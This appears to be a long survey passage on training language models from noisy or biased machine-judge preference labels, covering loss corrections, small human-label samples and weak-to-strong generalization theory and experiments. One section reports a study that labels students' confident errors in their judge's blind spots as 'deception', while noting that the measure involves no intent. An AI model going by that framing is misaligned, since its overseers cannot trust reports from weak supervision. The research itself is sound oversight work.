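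Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models to add four-digit numbers using 40,000 examples, 5 percent of which had wrong sums. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It started to memorize the wrong digits only after step 5,000. Even then, its middle layers often contained the correct digit, which a later layer replaced.

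In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) describe the same order as a common finding in networks trained on partly wrong labels. They cite theoretical work that analyses this order when training stops early.

Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster at the start. Each training update used the whole dataset, and under those conditions a wrong label can affect the network more than a correct one. Du and colleagues also mention cases where a network memorizes first and finds the general rule much later.

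When a model learns general patterns before it memorises random errors, developers can reduce the damage from those errors by stopping training early or limiting how much of the model can change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites evidence that methods updating only a few parameters cope better with 20 to 60 percent label noise than full fine-tuning does. Neither measure should help much against a judge that prefers long answers, because that preference is a simple pattern that a student may well learn before subtler and more accurate ones.

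### Correcting the loss for random flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can build it into training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace the usual loss on each pair with

[(1 − η) · L(label as given) − η · L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2η)

Let A be the answer that the correct label would pick, and let L(A) and L(B) be the losses under the labels "A is better" and "B is better". The label is correct with probability 1 − η, in which case the numerator is (1 − η)L(A) − ηL(B). It is wrong with probability η, in which case the numerator is (1 − η)L(B) − ηL(A). In the average, the L(B) terms cancel, leaving [(1 − η)² − η²]L(A), which equals (1 − 2η)L(A). Dividing by 1 − 2η gives L(A), the loss under a clean label.

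When the flip rate η is 0.3, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the loss on the label as given minus 0.75 times the loss on the reversed label. These weights remove the distortion but magnify chance variation, so training still needs more data. In a test on film reviews, the researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels and trained models to write positive reviews. Ordinary direct preference optimization reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as training on clean labels.

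The correction assumes that η is known, that it is the same for every pair, and that flips do not depend on the content. In practice, the researchers choose the value of η that works best on held-out data. If that value is too high, L(B) is left with a negative weight, and training can lower the loss indefinitely by pushing the two answers' scores apart.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss that tolerates a high guess:

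−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η)

where Δ is the picked answer's lead in score. When a label strongly contradicts what the student has already learned, this loss becomes nearly flat and the label loses its influence. On a dialogue dataset with 0, 20 and 40 percent of labels flipped, a small Llama model trained in the ordinary way beat its starting model in 85, 80 and 70 percent of comparisons, with GPT-5 as the grader. With the new loss, the figures were 91, 90 and 86 percent.

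The proof for this loss assumes that one answer in every pair is indisputably better, so any label favouring the other is an error. Where people disagree about which answer is better, the loss would treat the minority's view as noise. Wang and colleagues extend the method to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, but each rate must still be below one half, so the method assumes there are no blind spots.

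A developer often can't tell from the labels alone whether they reflect random errors, real disagreement or bias. If one kind of answer wins 70 percent of the time, people may all prefer it while the judge flips 30 percent of the labels at random, or people may be split 70 to 30 and the judge may be reporting that accurately. The judge may also be biased. Telling these explanations apart requires labels from another source.

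### Adding a small number of human labels

A few trusted labels can be very valuable when a judge's errors are systematic. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves that a judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, once a developer has used trusted labels to tell which is which, because the developer can then reverse the first judge's verdicts. The judge that always prefers answers with invented sources can be corrected in the same way. A handful of human labels on pairs with such answers would reveal the problem, and reversing the judge's verdicts on those pairs would make them all correct. The judge that errs at random can't be corrected this way, because nothing distinguishes its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

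Xia and colleagues, whose definition of a biased judge appeared earlier, turn this idea into a training method that doesn't require anyone to identify the bias first. A developer has N pairs with machine labels and a much smaller number n with human labels, and has the judge label the human set as well. The new loss is

(average of L(machine label) over the N pairs) − (average of w · [L(machine label) − L(human label)] over the n pairs)

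The first part is ordinary training on the judge's verdicts. The second estimates how much those verdicts distort the loss and subtracts that amount. The weight w corrects for differences between the answers in the machine-labelled and human-labelled sets. It is large for answers common in the machine-labelled set but rare in the human-labelled one, and it equals 1 if the same model wrote both sets.

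As an example with invented numbers, suppose one candidate student favours long answers and another doesn't. Under the judge's labels, the first has a loss of 0.50 and the second 0.55, so ordinary training picks the first. On the human-labelled pairs, their losses are still 0.50 and 0.55 under the judge's labels, but 0.62 and 0.52 under people's labels. Subtracting the difference between the judge-label and human-label losses on these pairs gives corrected losses of 0.50 − (0.50 − 0.62) = 0.62 and 0.55 − (0.55 − 0.52) = 0.52, so training now picks the second student.

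One could also train on the human labels alone. The advantage of the combination is that pairs on which the judge and the person agree add nothing to the correction, and so add no chance variation either. Xia and colleagues prove that the student's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order of

√(v/N) + √(vν/n)

plus a term for errors in estimating w. Here v measures how flexible the student is, and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. With human labels alone, the corresponding term is √(v/n). If N is very large and ν is 0.2, each human label therefore does the work of about five.

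The proof requires that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's preferences and that the student can represent them. It also requires the human-labelled set to cover the kinds of answers in the machine-labelled set. (A second method from the same researchers estimates people's preference probabilities directly and does without the Bradley-Terry formula.)

For most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues made "machine" labels by flipping 40 percent of the original labels at random, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. In two further tests, a real model served as the judge and a more capable model stood in for people. The table shows the percentage of each student's answers that beat reference answers when the students wrote with little randomness. The last column shows how much of the gap between training on uncorrected labels and training on all-correct labels the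 correction closed.

| Task and source of machine labels | No correction | Corrected | All labels correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92 |
| Dialogue, Qwen3 1.7B as judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60 |
| Summaries, Qwen3 30B as judge (second method) | 77.6 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 21 |

The method is meant for systematic errors, but it did best on random ones. The rows also differ in other ways, including the grader, so the difference in results may not be due to the type of error.

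It is also unclear how much the machine labels contributed. By the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule, a label with a 40 percent chance of being wrong carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as a correct one. The four fifths of the data with only flipped labels would then hold less information than the fifth with correct labels. The main comparisons don't include a student trained on that fifth alone. In the last test in the table, giving the trusted labels extra weight raised the win rate from 79.0 to 82.4 percent, which suggests that much of what the student learned came from them.

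The correction can fail because it pulls the student towards the trusted labels, including any bias in them. If a stronger model supplies those labels, as in the last two tests, the mistakes it shares with the judge will remain, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that models share many. The correction can also fail through memorization. On a pair where the judge and the person disagree, the difference between the two losses equals the student's score for the person's choice minus its score for the judge's, so training keeps pushing that gap up and the push never weakens. A large student could widen the gap by memorizing those few pairs without learning what they have in common.

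The human sample may also miss a systematic error. If a judge is reliably wrong about a kind of prompt that makes up one in 200, a random sample of 400 human labels will contain two such prompts on average, but has a 13 percent chance of containing none. In that case, the estimated distortion for that kind of prompt would be zero, and the student would learn the judge's mistake from all the machine labels that contain it.

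## How a student can filter out its judge's errors

The corrections described so far all need labels from someone other than the judge. A student can also avoid some of its judge's errors without such labels, if the errors follow a pattern that the student can't represent or hasn't yet learned when training stops.

Most of the theory is about numerical scores rather than verdicts on pairs, and measures error as the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Researchers developed much of it to explain *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a stronger student outperforms the weaker model that labelled its training data.

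### Splitting the judge's error in two

Let f be the correct scores according to the reference standard and g = f + e the judge's scores, where e is the judge's error. The student can learn any function in some set S, such as the set of all weighted sums of the features it already computes. Given enough of the judge's scores, it learns the member of S closest to g. If S contains every weighted sum of its members, this is the orthogonal projection of g onto S, written Pg.

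The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the student ends up with Pf + Pe. Its own error is

Pf + Pe − f = Pe − (f − Pf)

Pe lies inside S and f − Pf is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squares add:

student's risk = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the average square over all answers, and risk means average squared error. The first term is the student's unavoidable error, which it would have even with perfect labels. The second is the part of the judge's error inside the student's representation. The judge's risk splits in a similar way:

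judge's risk = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖²

The student is therefore more accurate than the judge when the part of the judge's error it filters out, ‖e − Pe‖², is larger than the student's own unavoidable error.

Suppose half the answers are long and half are short, and that, independently of length, half have genuine citations and half have invented ones. The student can detect length but can't tell whether a citation is genuine. Genuine citations add √2 to the correct score and invented ones subtract √2, so the student's unavoidable error is 2.

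The judge's scores are off by 2 points in a direction that depends on the citations, and by 1 point in a direction that depends on length. The judge's risk is 4 + 1 = 5. The student can't reproduce the citation error, so its risk is 2 + 1 = 3. If the length error were 2 points and the citation error 1, the judge's risk would still be 5, but the student would inherit the larger error and its risk would be 2 + 4 = 6.

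Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use the same numbers in an abstract version of this example and argue that developers shouldn't choose judges by accuracy alone. A judge with a risk of 3, all of it from length, would leave this student with a risk of 5, so the less accurate judge with the large citation error is the better choice. In a simulated group of judges whose errors had no particular direction, the rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70. It fell to 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

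### Why unlabelled data can't settle the matter

Li and Cai prove that a developer may be unable to tell which case applies by studying how judges score answers, even with unlimited answers and several judges.

In their example, each answer has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. One judge gives the score 2u + z + v and another gives −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so the first judge's labels teach it 2u + z. Consider two possibilities for the correct score:

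| Correct score | First judge's risk | Its student's risk |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the top row, for instance, the judge's error is 1.5u + z, and 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student's error also includes −v, which adds 1. If the top row is true, the student trained on the first judge's scores is worse than its judge and the student trained on the second judge's scores is better than its judge; if the bottom row is true, both results are reversed. The answers, the judges' scores and the trained students are identical in both cases, so any method the developer uses to decide whether a student beats its judge will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

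A modest number of trusted labels can show which students would beat their judges. In simulations, Li and Cai tried to identify these students with at most a 10 percent chance of any mistake. When the part of the scores that the student couldn't learn was the same for every judge, this took about 100 labels, whether there were 2 judges or 256. When those parts were unrelated, it took 175 labels for 2 judges and 749 for 256. Real judges could require more or fewer labels, depending on how noisy the labels are and how close the comparison is.

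### When disagreement measures improvement

If the student can represent the correct scores exactly, its unavoidable error is zero, and it improves on the judge by ‖e − Pe‖². This equals ‖g − Pg‖², the average squared gap between the judge's scores and the student's. A developer can measure this gap, called the *misfit*, without knowing any correct scores.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version:

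student's risk ≤ judge's risk − misfit

The proof only requires S to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in S is also in S. The judge, the student and the truth can be treated as the corners of a triangle, where the student is the point of S closest to the judge. A small step from the student towards the truth stays inside S, so it can't end closer to the judge. The angle at the student must therefore be at least 90 degrees, which means the squared distance from judge to truth is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

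The result assumes squared error, a convex S that contains the truth, and a student that has found the best possible fit to the judge's scores over all answers. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels, but its bound has extra terms. The terms that depend on the number of labels shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

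These terms matter in practice. In one experiment, eight small models each labelled data on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and a larger model learned from each set of labels. The student with the smallest value of judge's risk minus misfit was the most accurate, so the theory helped to choose between students. But its risk was 1.07, above its idealized bound of 0.90. All eight students exceeded their idealized bounds, by 0.04 to 0.17.

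Misfit also can't show that the student is the better model. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model do the labelling instead, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. A student that disagrees with its judge may be filtering out errors or failing to learn what the judge gets right.

Preference training usually uses the Bradley-Terry loss, a form of cross-entropy, instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the misfit result to cross-entropy. For students whose functions don't form a convex set, the paper considers blends of k functions, and its bound has an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

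*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assumes neither a convex set nor a student that can represent the truth. It averages over many possible training runs, each with a slightly different judge and student. The same student could have come from any of several judges, and if its predictions match the average of those judges, the extra error term disappears and the student improves on its judge by the full misfit. In one ridge-regression example, making the student large enough guarantees this.

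Under squared error, the misfit then equals the variation of the judges around their average. The student loses the quirks of the particular judge that trained it but keeps any bias that all possible judges share.

### Repeated self-distillation

Self-distillation uses a model's predictions as labels to train a new model of the same design. The new model is often more accurate, even though the predictions add no new information. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains this with a form of ridge regression, which fits the labels while penalizing complicated functions.

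Ridge regression treats the labels as a sum of separate patterns, or directions, and keeps a fraction of each:

d / (d + c)

where d measures how strongly the direction shows up in the model's features and c is the size of the penalty. With c = 1, a direction with d = 9 keeps 0.9 of its size and one with d = 1 keeps 0.5. If the next model trains on these predictions with the same penalty, the same fractions apply again. After three rounds the strong direction stands at 0.9³ = 0.729 and the weak one at 0.5³ = 0.125.

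Whether this helps depends on where the judge's error lies. The table starts from labels that have a correct component and a mistaken one, each of size 1 and in a different direction.

| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction | Risk if the weak direction is the mistake | Risk if the strong direction is the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
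| 2 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.12 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.42 | 1.12 |

Three rounds remove most of the judge's error if it is in the weak direction, but further rounds do harm because the correct component fades too. If the error is in the strong direction, every student is worse than the judge. A judge's preference for long answers could easily be in the strong direction, and a subtle point of accuracy in the weak one.

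The constant fractions are a simplification. Mobahi and colleagues fix how closely each model must fit its labels, so the penalty changes from round to round, and eventually the model predicts zero for every input. They ran more than ten rounds with neural networks on two standard sets of small images. Accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined, as the theory predicts.

*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) keeps the penalty fixed but mixes the model's predictions with the original labels. If those labels came from the judge, mixing them in would bring back some of the error that the first round removed.

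The judge and the student can also use different penalties. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that when the judge's penalty was too small, a student can reach lower error than the judge. Such a judge has fitted noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty removes some of that noise.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

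A student that can represent all of its judge's errors may still avoid them if it learns the correct patterns first. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how much this can help. In their networks, the first layer has fixed random weights and training changes only the output layer. The judge has a limited number of neurons but has learned from correct labels as well as its size allows. The student has infinitely many neurons, starts from zero and sees only the judge's scores.

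By time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of each pattern in those scores, where ψ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. At t = 5 it has learned 99 percent of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 5 percent of one with ψ = 0.01. The judge's errors are mostly in patterns near the limit of what the judge can represent. If the correct function is simpler than those patterns, the student learns it well before it learns the errors.

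If the student's training stops at the right time, its risk is proportional to the square of the judge's. Suppose the inputs have d dimensions, the judge has d³ neurons and the correct function is quadratic. The judge's risk then shrinks in proportion to 1/d and the student's to 1/d². Ignoring constant factors, for d = 100 the judge's risk is 0.01 and the student's is 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette also show that no stopping time can do better than the square.

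The result requires inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a correct function with a single level of complexity. It also relies on an approximation that treats the random features as Gaussian, which the researchers checked in simulations but haven't proved for this two-stage training. If the correct function mixes simple and complicated parts, the best time to stop training for one part may be too late for another. In one such mixture, the student's risk scales as the judge's risk to the power 5/3 instead of 2.

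Without early stopping, the student ends up reproducing the judge and so doesn't improve on it. Even with early stopping, the student can't recover anything too complicated for the judge to represent. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the judge can't represent a small part of the correct function, and no stopping time lets the student improve on the judge by more than a constant factor.

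A student that learns its own features can sometimes get past that limit. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study artificial images that contain easy clues, hard clues or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy clue and the tail a hard one. Their judge is a linear network that can't use hard clues, so it guesses on images that contain only those. It uses the easy clues to label images with both kinds correctly. The student, a two-layer network, can learn from those labelled images what the hard clues mean, and then classify images that contain only hard clues.

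In their simulation, 30 percent of images had only hard clues, and the judge was right 85 percent of the time. The size of the student's training set made a large difference:

- With 75 images, the student memorized the labels and did about as well as the judge.
- With 2,000, it fitted the labels and ended up better than the judge.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it went on to fit the judge's mistakes.

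Oh and colleagues prove that in the last case there is a stopping time at which the student correctly labels even the training images that the judge mislabelled. They observed the later decline in experiments but haven't proved it. Their explanation is that once the student fits the correct labels, those labels hardly affect training, so the wrong labels dominate it and the student unlearns the hard clues.

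The proof requires the easy clues to be easier to learn than the hard ones, and images with both kinds of clue to be common enough relative to images with only hard clues. It also helps that the judge's errors on the hard images are mostly random, because its guesses there are close to coin flips. A judge that consistently misread the hard clue would be harder to overcome.

A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave weaker support. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its judge with 500 images, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the students' accuracy typically varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

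### With enough labels, a strong student learns the mistakes

There is a Bayesian reason to expect filtering to fail as students become more capable. The training labels could follow the reference standard with occasional random errors, or they could follow the judge's own rule, including its mistakes. The second explanation predicts the labels better, so a student that can represent both will come to favour it.

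This can happen quickly. Suppose the judge is systematically wrong on 20 percent of pairs. The judge's rule predicts every label with certainty. The explanation with random slips gives a probability of 0.8 to each label that matches the reference standard and 0.2 to each that doesn't. The odds therefore move towards the judge's rule by an average factor of

1 / (0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2) ≈ 1.65

per label. A student that began a million to one against the judge's rule would reach even odds after about 28 labels, and a preference dataset may hold tens of thousands.

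The argument assumes that the student can represent the judge's rule, which a student only somewhat stronger than the judge may be unable to do. A judge may follow one rule on some pairs and a conflicting rule on others, and a student that knows both rules may still be unable to predict which one the judge will use. To copy the judge exactly, the student would need to model the full pattern of the judge's errors, which can take more capacity than doing the task well. Filtering could therefore work when the student is moderately stronger than its judge and fail when it is much stronger.

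Giving each label less weight only delays the problem, because enough labels will still outweigh any starting preference. To prevent it, a developer has to limit the total influence of the judge's labels, however many there are. Early stopping and the penalty β for moving away from the starting model both do this roughly, but they also limit what the student can learn from the judge's correct labels.

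### Applying the theory to language models

Li and Cai's formulas and the random-feature results describe students with fixed features, but training a language model changes its features. The set S therefore changes during training, and a model that couldn't represent a judge's error at the start might be able to by the end. The theory also concerns students that predict a judge's scores, which describes a reward model fairly well but not a student that learns to write whatever scores highest.

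Many of the biases above involve length, lists, flattery or confident tone. Any modern language model can represent these, so limited capacity won't stop a student from learning them. As noted earlier, early stopping probably won't help much against a preference for length either.

Errors that come from a judge's ignorance seem easier to filter out. A student that already knows algebra from its earlier training may find the correct rule easier to learn than the judge's muddled version. Moniri and Hassani prove something similar for a simple nonlinear model, in which the student learns easy features from the judge and uses its broader earlier training to learn hard ones that the judge can't capture. It isn't clear how often a language model's earlier training favours the correct rule. That training may also include text written by the judge or similar models, and a student that has already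 seen the judge's typical mistakes will find them easier to imitate.

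## Experiments with students trained by weaker or equal judges

Researchers can test directly whether a language model's earlier training outweighs a weak judge's mistakes. They have a small model label some data, train a much larger model on the labels, and compare both models with the reference standard. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI to rehearse for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

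They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model then learned from those labels, and a second copy of the larger model learned from correct ones. The second copy's score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from judge to ceiling that the student covers:

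PGR = (student − judge) / (ceiling − judge)

In the earlier table of invented scores, the strong student with a weak judge scored 76, its judge scored 62, and the version trained on human labels scored 84. The student's PGR is therefore 14/22, or 64 percent. The formula ignores the student's starting score, so PGR can be positive even when training made the student worse. In the table's last row, training with a misleading judge lowered the student's score from 78 to 72, yet its PGR is 10/22, or 45 percent.

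Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and three kinds of task. On 22 standard language datasets, on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its judge was a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Adding a loss term that encourages the student to make confident predictions, even when they contradict the judge, raised this to nearly 80 percent.

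Burns and colleagues got their worst results on the task closest to machine preference labelling, in which the student learned a reward model from a small judge's verdicts on ChatGPT answers. They called generalization on this task "particularly poor". Training the student on the text of the data beforehand helped, but it still performed far below a student trained on ground-truth labels. They concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to models that are more capable than their supervisors.

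### Judges no larger than the student

In most of their experiments, Lee and colleagues used a judge much larger than the student. When they used a judge of the student's own size instead, people preferred the student's summaries to those of its starting model 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the large judge. The small judge and the starting model were both versions of PaLM 2 XS, but the judge had been trained to follow general instructions and the starting model to summarize Reddit posts.

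Leaving out the reward model made more difference than the judge's size. When the small judge rated each answer directly, people preferred the student to its starting model 74 percent of the time, and to the student trained through a reward model 60 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, in the run mentioned earlier where the starting model was also the judge, people preferred the student to its starting model 66 percent of the time. The trained students tended to write longer answers, which can sway raters, but the main students stayed ahead after the researchers corrected for length.

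Lee and colleagues also had people rate single responses as harmless or harmful. The raters marked 88 percent of responses as harmless from the student trained on machine labels, 76 percent from the student trained on human labels, and 64 percent from the starting model. This test used the large judge. The results show that machine labels can work better than human labels for training harmlessness, which is close to a matter of values, but they don't show that a student can be more harmless than its judge.

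Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a judge with 125 million parameters, OPT-125M, on part of a human-labelled set of conversations and had it label the rest. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters then learned either from the judge's labels or from the original human labels for the same conversations. Those trained on the judge's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, or better. Results were similar with a larger OPT judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained in the same way. GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the human labels, sometimes did worse as a judge than OPT-125M.

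When the small judge contradicted the human label, it picked the better answer nearly half the time. For example, if the judge and the human labels disagree on 40 percent of pairs and the judge is right on 48 percent of those, the human labels are more accurate overall by only 1.6 percentage points. It would then be unsurprising that students learned about equally well from either.

However, the reference standard in these comparisons was a reward model, which may share the small judge's biases. Tao and Li got consistent results with other reward models, but those may share the biases too. They also had GPT-4 compare the two kinds of student, and each won about half the time. GPT-4 is another machine judge, and with only 100 prompts, chance could move a win rate by 10 points either way. The small judge's labels were probably about as useful as the crowd workers'. The claim that it can surpass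 human judgement needs to be checked against careful human labels.

### Beating the judge on one dataset but not another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether a student that beats its judge on one preference dataset also does well on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small judge on half of the training data with its original labels, had the judge label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the judge's labels. The judges were a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each student came from its judge's family. Judges and students were all reward models with the same task, picking the better of two answers.

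The table shows the percentage of pairs that the Llama models got right after training on the HelpSteer3 dataset. SEAM is an earlier method in which the strong model writes reasons for each label and the weak model makes the final choice. ANCHOR is Le and colleagues' own remedy.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
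| Student, SEAM | 58.4 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Same model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The ordinary student beats its judge on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it does little better than a coin toss. Le and colleagues measure this with three numbers:

- *Raw gain* is the student's lead over its judge on the training dataset, here 1.7 points.
- *Out-of-distribution gain* is its lead on another dataset, here 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful.
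- The *net transfer score* is the out-of-distribution gain minus any points by which the student falls below its judge on the training dataset.

The third number is lower for students that do well elsewhere only because they failed to learn the original task. The SEAM student scores 9.95 points above its judge on Anthropic Helpful but 15.67 below it on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

Ordinary students scored below the judge in only one of 24 tests on a new dataset, by 0.04 points. Averaged over all the datasets and both model families, they led the judge by 1.2 points on the training dataset and 2.4 points on the others. But the gap between them and students of the same size trained on the tested dataset's own labels grew from 1.0 point on the training dataset to 6.4 points on new ones.

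The judge's labels account for little of the performance gap across datasets. A student trained on the original labels of one dataset still trails by 5.2 points on another, and using the judge's labels widens the gap by only 1.15 points. The datasets differ a great deal. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's original labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Part of what looks like poor generalization may be disagreement between the datasets' original labels.

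ANCHOR aims to stop the student from losing general knowledge as it adapts to one dataset. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss on the judge's labels + λ · (average squared change in the student's activations)

The activations are the numbers in the model's last layer as it reads each answer, and the change is the difference between them and the frozen copy's activations. With λ at 0.0001, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved on all three datasets. The extra loss from using a judge's labels on new datasets fell from 1.15 points to 0.23, averaged over all experiments. Training took about 14 percent longer.

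Le and colleagues also tried early stopping, which, under the theory, should help when a student learns correct patterns before it learns its judge's errors. On HelpSteer3, early stopping raised the Llama student's lead over its judge from 1.7 to 2.5 points, but the Qwen student fell further behind its judge, from 3.1 to 3.8 points.

Even with ANCHOR, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 trailed its small judge by 2.6 points on Anthropic Helpful, though it slightly beat the judge on HelpSteer3. The same Qwen model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the judge on Anthropic Helpful, so better labels would not have been enough to close the gap.

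### A recovered gap of 1,537 percent

One of Le and colleagues' Qwen students recovered 1,537.5 percent of the gap. It learned from a harmlessness dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, using the confidence term from Burns and colleagues. Its judge scored 87.97, the ceiling was 88.05 and the student scored 89.20, so

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4

The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08 points in PGR's denominator amount to a single pair. The student's lead over its judge is about 15 pairs. Scores varied between training runs by 0.4 to 0.8 points, several times that denominator. On another harmlessness dataset, the same student was 0.4 points worse than its judge. PGR is informative only when the ceiling is well above the judge; otherwise, plain differences in accuracy are safer.

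This student also scored higher than the model trained on the original labels, which is supposed to be the upper limit. The gap may be due to chance, but a judge trained on thousands of human labels can smooth out some of their random errors, and its probabilities carry more information than a choice alone. Its labels could therefore sometimes be better training data than the human labels it learned from.

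### Confident errors where the judge was unsure

A student can beat its judge on average and still make new mistakes. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs on which the judge was close to undecided and the student was confidently wrong. They call these the judge's blind spots, meaning that the judge is unsure, not that it is mostly wrong. They call the student's errors "deception" and measure it as the share of the student's errors for which the student's confidence in the better answer is below 0.25 while the judge's confidence is between 0.25 and 0.75. This measure does not involve intent.

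The researchers trained Llama models on two preference datasets. Judges learned from human labels through either supervised training or reinforcement learning, and students learned from the judges through either method. The table gives the percentage of each student's errors that were of this kind.

| Judge's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic's HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 0.2 | 2.3 |
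| Supervised | Reinforcement | 1.9 | 16.2 |
| Reinforcement | Supervised | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7 | 7.3 |

With the same kind of judge and the same data, reinforcement learning always produced more of these errors than supervised training. That fits the earlier formula for the trained student, in which a small β magnifies slight preferences. The student hardly inherited these errors from the judge, because the judge had no strong preference either way.

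Osooli and colleagues propose the spread of a student's confidence scores as a warning sign. The spread's rank correlation with the share of such errors was 0.93 across the eight settings, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. Some of this correlation is built in, because a student whose scores all sit near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong about anything. The spread also doesn't fully explain the share of errors. On HH-RLHF, the student with the widest spread had less than half the error share of the student with the next widest.

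### Deciding which labels to trust

Removing a judge's wrong labels before training improves the student, and the judge's activations contain information missing from its verdicts that can help identify those labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a judge's final activations, the probability that its answer was correct. They trained the network on questions with known answers, used it to score the judge's answers to other questions, and trained the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

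Uzunoğlu and colleagues used factual questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, so the labels were answers rather than preferences. On factual questions, the judge was a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that got 52.6 percent right, and the largest student had 14 billion parameters. That student scored 79.4 percent before training, 86.0 after training on randomly chosen labels from the judge, 87.1 after training on trusted labels and 87.0 after training on correct ones. Under the PGR formula, the student would have recovered 78 percent of the gap before any training, so the researchers measure recovery from the student's own starting score. On that measure, it recovered 87 percent with random labels and 101 percent with trusted ones.

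In chess, the same large student solved 44.1 percent of the puzzles when trained on trusted labels and 39.9 percent when trained on an equal number of correct ones. The small judge solved 6.9 percent. The trusted set favoured easier puzzles, but the student scored only 35.9 percent when trained on a random set with the same mix of difficulty. Most of the advantage came from the choice of examples. About 5 percent of the trusted labels were wrong according to the dataset, and replacing them with the official moves lowered the student's score slightly, to 43.6 percent. A chess engine rated many of the "wrong" moves as better than the official ones.

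The method needs correct labels for some related task, and its estimates got worse when the form of the task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Preferences have no equivalent of a chess engine to supply correct labels, so a trust score for verdicts would have to be trained on human labels, including any bias in them.

### Claude agents search for better methods

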